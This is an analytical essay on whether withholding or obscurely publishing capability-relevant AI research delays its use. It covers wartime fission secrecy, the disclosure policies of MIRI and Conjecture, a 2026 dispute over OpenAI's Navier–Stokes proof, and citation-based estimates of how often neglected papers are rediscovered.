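On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. The fluid starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth outside force. The proof resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

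Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had proved a closely related result but had not yet released it. They showed that a smooth force could produce the same kind of breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Buckmaster dated the result to 15 August. A computer had checked the proof by 22 August, but the pair wanted to write a version people could read before publishing.

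According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and set their newest model to work on all the open ones. The group that found the proof, about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

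Buckmaster found the choice of method suspicious. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of forcing the fluid, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else using it. He did not think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. When he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, he got no answer. He stressed that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

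OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It had assigned separate groups of agents to each of the four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a smooth force. Its agents had also solved a different version of the Euler problem, with no outside force. At first OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI later told the New York Times that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The pair had worked on the project for about a year, but their main results came within those two months.

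OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the pair's Euler proof both use a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches otherwise appeared to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this. The shared use of a force doesn't settle the matter, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and might have learned the approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. No independent investigation has established what influenced the model.

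The rumour reached OpenAI 17 days after the pair got their result. If OpenAI's account is right, a false rumour with no mathematical details was enough to start an effort that succeeded in four days. Buckmaster suspects instead that the method itself leaked, possibly through a rival's software. Authors who want to keep a result secret now have to consider where they draft it, as well as whom they tell.

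Terence Tao warned that even a rumour of progress on a major problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising research directions, which would damage the field.

### When silence is a signal

In 1939, Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and asked fellow physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. That month, physicists in Germany alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear energy. When several teams have the same result, the team least worried about publishing can make it public even if the others withhold it.

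American physicists withheld results more widely from 1940, when a committee under Gregory Breit began asking journals to hold back papers on fission. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, looked through foreign journals while serving in the air force and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin, arguing that the silence showed that America was working on a bomb.

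Flerov's letter to Stalin is good evidence that an expert can notice when results are being withheld. The evidence that the letter caused the Soviet bomb programme is weak. It is unclear whether Stalin read it, and Soviet intelligence had also obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941, so the government would have learned of the danger anyway.

The halt in publication may also have slowed the German reactor project. Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite in 1941, found much higher absorption, probably because of impurities, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because at least one German physicist suspected the impurities, and cost was another reason to reject graphite.

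The writer Gregory Cochran has suggested, not entirely seriously, that a government in this position should keep the same scientists publishing while making their papers steadily less useful. An unknown AI theorist who stops posting reveals very little, but a well-known group that suddenly stops publishing on one topic draws attention to it, as the fission researchers did.

### Non-disclosure at AI safety organisations

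The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new research private unless it explicitly decided to publish. It wanted its researchers to follow ideas without first worrying about who might misuse them. In 2020 MIRI reported that its main new research programme had largely failed, and by 2024 it had turned mostly to policy and public communication. Because MIRI released so little of the research, outsiders can't tell whether withholding it kept anything dangerous from spreading.

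Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into three levels. Only listed individuals may know about a secret project, only certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Anyone at the company can ask to start a project as secret, and the default is to agree. A private project can become public only if all its members consent and most of a panel of trusted outsiders approve.

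Conjecture justified the restrictions with a calculation. If each of n people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that nobody leaks is pⁿ. With 30 people, that chance is 74% when p is 99%, but only 21% when p is 95% and 4% when p is 90%. At 95%, a leak becomes more likely than not once the group reaches 14 people. Real leaks aren't independent, because colleagues share training and habits, but the calculation shows why it matters to keep the group small.

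The policy covers even published techniques. Employees may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a published method for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the method. Conjecture also warned that reclassifying public information as secret could draw attention to it. It designed the policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies.

Secrecy of this kind makes work harder to coordinate. Conjecture listed duplicated projects, poor oversight and confusion about priorities among the risks of sharing too little. It also noted that most ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think. It has a rule that employees should share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which presumably makes mistakes harder to trace and leaves new colleagues with less to read.

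More recent accounts come from the discussion of *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said that his group had discussed how to make language models more capable at a retreat in early 2023. One idea was to give a model space to work through a problem, as a person uses pen and paper. The group wrote nothing about these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding, although its funding improved in 2026.

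Kulveit complained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Staying silent about the idea probably didn't delay it much, since other researchers had published on step-by-step reasoning in 2022.

One commenter suggested that researchers could get credit later for a withheld idea by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets them prove afterwards that they had written it. Another commenter had considered doing this but thought it was too much effort for an idea that its author does not intend to pursue, because proving that the idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

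Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising capable AI systems, said he now publishes less. Some of the work is too mundane to write up, some involves proprietary details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some would make competitors' products more valuable. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Much of the secrecy at leading companies is therefore commercial, and it can hide safety methods as easily as dangerous ones.

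Marks also thought that keeping research secret holds back science. Losing outside criticism probably hurts theory most, because years may pass before an experiment reveals an error.

### When publication helps defenders

An author deciding whether to withhold a result also has to consider who would benefit from seeing it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) offers a framework for comparing how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent misuse.

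They first consider what each side would have known anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. If misusers would soon have found the result themselves, withholding it mainly deprives defenders. They next consider how well each side can understand and apply what it reads. Publication then helps defence to the extent that it gets more people working on a solution, that an effective solution exists, and that defenders can deploy it widely and cheaply.

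It is often better to disclose a software flaw than to keep it secret, because an attacker may well find it independently, and once the manufacturer knows about it, a single update can protect millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their field. For example, if a paper makes it easier to imitate voices, no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

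The likely "misuser" of capability-relevant theory is a company that wants a stronger system. Such a company usually has more engineers and computing power than the safety researchers who might use the same theory. Obscure publication can then be a poor compromise, because it reaches too few safety researchers to produce much of a defence, while any developer willing to search can still find the paper. If a result would help both sides, an author might do better to share it privately with the people who need it, or to publish it prominently enough that safety researchers use it.

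Counterfactual possession is the hardest part to judge. Cocks could not have known in 1973 that outsiders would match him in under four years.

### Whether the larger leak is elsewhere

Ngo argued that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the past decade, mostly through prominent work at the leading companies. At OpenAI, they developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and applied it to language models. Human raters preferred a model trained this way to an ordinary fine-tuned model more than 100 times its size. Researchers concerned with safety also worked on WebGPT, a model that looked things up online and was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

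Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo's main criticism was that researchers had rationalised work they wanted to do anyway. He did not claim to be confident that faster progress had been bad for the world, and he credited MIRI with withholding research.

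If he is right, obscure papers account for little of what alignment research has contributed to capabilities so far. These projects had well-known authors, large budgets and working demonstrations, so John Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model did not apply to them. Withholding a paper would not have contained them, because anyone could see from using ChatGPT that the approach worked.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, has argued that the technique mattered less than this account implies, because ordinary training on good example conversations would have made ChatGPT about as influential. Ngo replied that the raters' strong preference for the smaller RLHF model is evidence against this. Another researcher pointed out that the comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, since the model had been trained to please the same raters.

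A commenter doubted that restraint would have achieved much, because Google, Facebook and university researchers would have continued without the people most worried about risk. Marks agreed that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was almost unavoidable because many faults that make a product less useful are alignment problems. He said he would have to rethink his career if such work had made things worse overall, but he thought Ngo had not weighed the benefits. These may include models that write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor.

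## An estimate of the protection obscurity gives

An ignored paper containing a useful idea has very roughly a 3% chance of becoming well cited in its second decade, if researchers search the literature no better than they used to. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. No published study estimates this chance, so it is calculated here. The calculation starts with the engineering and computer science papers in van Raan's main search. Of those 1,155,532 papers, 367 (0.032%) became well cited after ten years of neglect.

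### From ignored papers to useful ones

The 0.032% is an average over all ignored papers, most of which contain nothing that anyone would want, whereas a hazardous idea is useful by assumption. An author therefore needs to know the chance that a dormant paper wakes given that it is useful. Bayes' rule gives this as

P(wakes | useful) = P(useful | wakes) × P(wakes) / P(useful)

P(wakes) is the 0.032%. P(useful) is the share of dormant papers that contain something useful, and P(useful | wakes) is the same share among papers that woke. The simplest assumption is that every paper that woke was useful, so P(useful | wakes) is 1.

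Suppose about 320 of a million dormant papers wake, and all 320 are useful. If 1% of the million are useful, each of those 10,000 papers has a 3.2% chance of waking. If only 0.1% are useful, there are 1,000 such papers and the chance is 32%.

The 32% is probably too high. It assumes a standard of usefulness so strict that only one dormant paper in 1,000 meets it, yet it also assumes that all 320 awakened papers do. Many of the 320 would probably fail, because researchers also cite old papers as background or to give credit. If a third of them passed, the chance would be about 11%.

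### How many dormant papers are useful

Nobody has measured what share of dormant papers are useful. Patent citations give a rough bound, because they suggest, but don't prove, that a paper has a practical use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) matched US patents with about 23 million biomedical papers and found that patents cited 4% of them. Papers cited more often by other papers also tended to be cited more often by patents, so the figure for dormant papers is probably below 4%.

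Ke also found 6,166 papers that patents cited but no other paper did. Ke does not give the total number of uncited papers, so the percentage has to be estimated. Du, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge*, quote two estimates of how often papers go uncited. About 4% of biomedical papers from 2006 had no citations after ten years, and about 21% of papers in all fields since 1900 had none by 2015. At those rates, between 0.6 and 3.3 million of the 15.7 million papers in Ke's citation records were probably uncited, and patents cited somewhere between 0.2% and 1% of them.

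It is plausible that about 1% of dormant papers are useful, but the evidence is thin. It comes from biomedicine, where companies patent a lot, and patent examiners add some of the references. An AI company could also use a training method without patenting anything. For a better estimate, experts would need to test a random sample of dormant papers. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten useful papers if the share is 1%, and about one if it is 0.1%.

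Instead of assuming that every awakened paper was useful, the calculation can count a paper as useful only if a patent cites it. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* reports that patents cited 29% of the awakened engineering and computer science papers. A useful dormant paper then has about a 0.2% chance of waking if patents cite 4% of dormant papers, 0.9% if they cite 1%, and 5% if they cite 0.2%. The 3.2% figure is towards the top of that range.

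Awakened papers seem to attract patents for reasons beyond being well cited. Du and colleagues took 20,000 papers from *Nature* and *Science* that each had at least 200 citations, and compared the 200 that scientists recognised latest with the 200 that they recognised and then dropped fastest. Patents cited 99 of the late papers and 70 of the early ones, even though many of the early ones had more citations overall. The gap with ordinary successful papers may be smaller, because the early papers went out of fashion quickly. Still, the result suggests that late recognition often reflects a practical use.

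### Many ideas and faster search

A research field publishes many ideas, and a small chance for each one can add up to a large chance that something gets out. If n independent ideas each have a chance p of waking, the chance that at least one wakes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 ideas at 3.2% each, this is about 96%.

The same formula applies to a single idea if AI search multiplies by n the rate at which useful dormant papers wake. The 3.2% chance becomes about 28% if the rate rises tenfold and about 96% if it rises a hundredfold.

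| Useful share of dormant papers | One useful paper, past rate | Ten independent papers, or one at 10 times the rate | 100 independent papers, or one at 100 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 28% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 98% | Over 99% |

Nobody knows how much AI search raises the rate. The lost solutions to Erdős problems suggest a large increase when someone can state exactly what they are looking for. But search cannot supply a missing technology. If half of all useful dormant papers depend on technology that will not exist within the decade, even perfect search would not raise the average paper's chance of returning in that time above 50%.

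The 96% for 100 ideas also assumes that they wake independently, which is unrealistic. Ke and colleagues mapped the citations among the 100 physics papers with the highest beauty coefficients. In three of the four largest groups of linked papers, the papers woke in the same year. Sleeping beauties also cluster by author. The physicists Kostelecky and Samuel together wrote six of van Raan's 389 physics cases. If each of their papers had only the average chance of waking, we would expect far less than one case even from 100 dormant papers. Some of this clustering may reflect unusually good work, but papers on one subject also become useful for the same reasons.

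Suppose the 100 ideas form ten groups of ten, and the ideas in each group either all wake or all stay dormant. The chance that anything wakes falls from 96% to 28%. If all 100 belong to one group, it falls to 3.2%. The average number of ideas that wake is 3.2 in every case, so grouping makes awakenings rarer but larger. Rarer, larger awakenings may be worse for theory that could make AI more powerful, because ideas on the same subject are the easiest to combine.

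Better search also affects every subject at once, so it would raise the risk for all of an author's 100 ideas even if they were on unrelated topics.

### Reasons the estimate may be too low

The 0.032% figure applies only to papers that have already gone ten years with little attention. A new paper may attract more attention before then, as roughly three in ten of the physics papers in van Raan's data did.

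Van Raan also counted a paper as awake only if it averaged at least five citations a year for a decade, but dangerous use may need only one capable reader, such as the pioneer Steven Byrnes worried about. For example, in 2001 Lu and Dahn published a study of a metal oxide important for sodium-ion battery cathodes. Van Raan and Winnink report that no paper cited it for ten years, but a patent cited it after seven.

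Such cases may be much more common than awakenings. If 1% of dormant papers are useful and patents cite 0.2% of dormant papers, inventors or patent examiners have noticed up to a fifth of the useful ones. That is about six times the 3.2% that wake. The comparison is rough because the 0.2% comes from biomedicine and some of those patents probably cite a paper only as background.

The number of sleeping beauties found also depends heavily on how many citations a year a paper must receive after waking. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) found that doubling this requirement cuts the number of cases by a factor of about 50. A count of the most successful awakenings therefore misses a great many smaller ones. They measured this trend only above five citations a year, so we can't use it to estimate how many papers find one or two serious users.

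Some papers wake after the twenty years that van Raan's main search covered. Among medical papers from 1980–84 that slept for at least ten years, van Raan and Winnink counted 75 that woke in years 11–15, 49 in years 16–20, 26 in years 21–25 and 35 in years 26–30. The third decade therefore added about half as many awakenings as the second. If engineering is similar, the 3.2% would rise to nearly 5% over thirty years.

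Independent rediscovery adds another way for the idea to return, and none of these figures include it.

### Reasons the estimate may be too high

An awakening may not lead to dangerous use. Patents cited 29% of the awakened engineering and computer science papers, and scientists may have valued many of the rest for reasons that don't interest a developer. If only the papers cited by patents were put to practical use, the 3.2% would fall to 0.9%.

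Some awakenings also happen only after a rediscovery, as with Larry Romans's supergravity paper, and those do not count as failures of obscurity.

In van Raan's physics data, papers without any citations in their first decade woke at about one fortieth of the average rate. But a smaller share of these papers is probably useful. If that share is also one fortieth of the average, a useful uncited paper is as likely to wake as any other useful dormant paper.

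The difference between 50 citations and one capable reader is probably the largest of these corrections, so the 3.2% more likely understates than overstates the chance that somebody uses a valuable dormant paper. It may still overstate the chance of dangerous use, because most users have no interest in building more powerful AI.

### Protection as delay

Since other people may rediscover an idea anyway, obscurity and secrecy both mainly buy time. A simple model can show how much. Suppose rediscovery happens at a constant rate r per year and revival of the published paper at a constant rate h. The average wait until someone uses the idea is then

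1 / (r + h)

A 3.2% chance over ten years corresponds to an h of about 0.33% a year. For a withheld result, h is zero. The table lists the average wait in years.

| How the author handles the result | Easy to rediscover (4 years on average) | Hard to rediscover (20 years on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds it | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Publishes it obscurely, past search | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| Publishes it obscurely, search 10 times as effective | 3.5 | 12.1 |
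| Publishes it obscurely, search 100 times as effective | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Four years is close to the lead GCHQ had on factoring-based encryption. For an idea like that, obscure publication would have shortened the delay by less than three weeks at past search rates. An author would gain little by withholding it, and would lose the criticism and collaboration that publication brings. For an idea that is hard to rediscover, publication would shorten the delay by about eight years if search improved tenfold.

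Constant rates are a simplification. A breakthrough elsewhere can suddenly make an idea useful, and the rate of revival may differ between a paper's first and second decades. The table is therefore better for comparing choices than for predicting when an idea will return.

Delay is most valuable when people use the time to reduce the harm. Suppose safety researchers need five years to finish a method that would make a new kind of AI system safer, and the idea behind the system is hard to rediscover. If its author withholds the idea, it has a 78% chance of staying unused for those five years. If the author publishes it obscurely, the chance is 77% at past search rates, 66% if search improves tenfold and 15% if it improves a hundredfold.

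Delay is worth less if nobody is working on a defence, or if the researchers working on one need the unpublished result. Delay can also make the idea's arrival more abrupt. Jürgen Schmidhuber estimates that the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years. At that rate, computing would be 100 times cheaper when an idea returned ten years late, and developers could use the idea on a much larger scale straight away.

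### Features that change the risk

An author can't calculate the risk for one particular paper, but some features make a result more or less likely to find a use.

| Feature | More likely to find a use | More likely to stay unused |
|---|---|---|
| Missing components | Everything else the idea needs exists or is close | It needs hardware, data or another insight that nobody is close to having |
| Cost of testing | A small experiment would show whether it works | Only a very expensive training run would show it |
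| Use in other fields | It is a general method with an evident use elsewhere | It applies only to one specialised or outdated system |
| The author's future | The author is likely to become prominent or demonstrate related work | The author stays little known or leaves the subject |
| Links to other work | It belongs to a series or sits close to a well-known paper | It has few links to work that people read |
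| Ease of search | It answers a question that people already ask | It answers a question that nobody has thought to ask |
| Early attention | A patent or another field has already cited it | Nobody has cited it |

A missing component gives the strongest protection, because even a reader who understands the paper perfectly can't use the idea without it. But other people control when that protection ends. "Quantum Random Walks" (1993), for instance, had no influence on when quantum computers would arrive.

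Uses in another field are easy to overlook. Du and colleagues found that computer-technology patents drew on delayed-recognition papers from psychology, physics and mathematics.

A low citation count can overstate how obscure a paper is if the paper is linked to famous work. D'Eath and Payne published three consecutive papers in 1992 on the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Van Raan thinks later researchers probably cited only the first, which made the other two look forgotten. Anyone who read the first could easily have found the others.

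Deep neglect makes a paper less likely to be rediscovered, but it does not limit the paper's impact if it is. *Sleeping beauties cited in patents* found that a sleeping beauty's citation rate during its sleep did not predict its later scientific or technological impact.

An author can watch for citations from patents and unfamiliar fields, which Du and colleagues suggest as early signs of an awakening. For anyone worried about misuse, this warning comes late, because someone has already found the paper.
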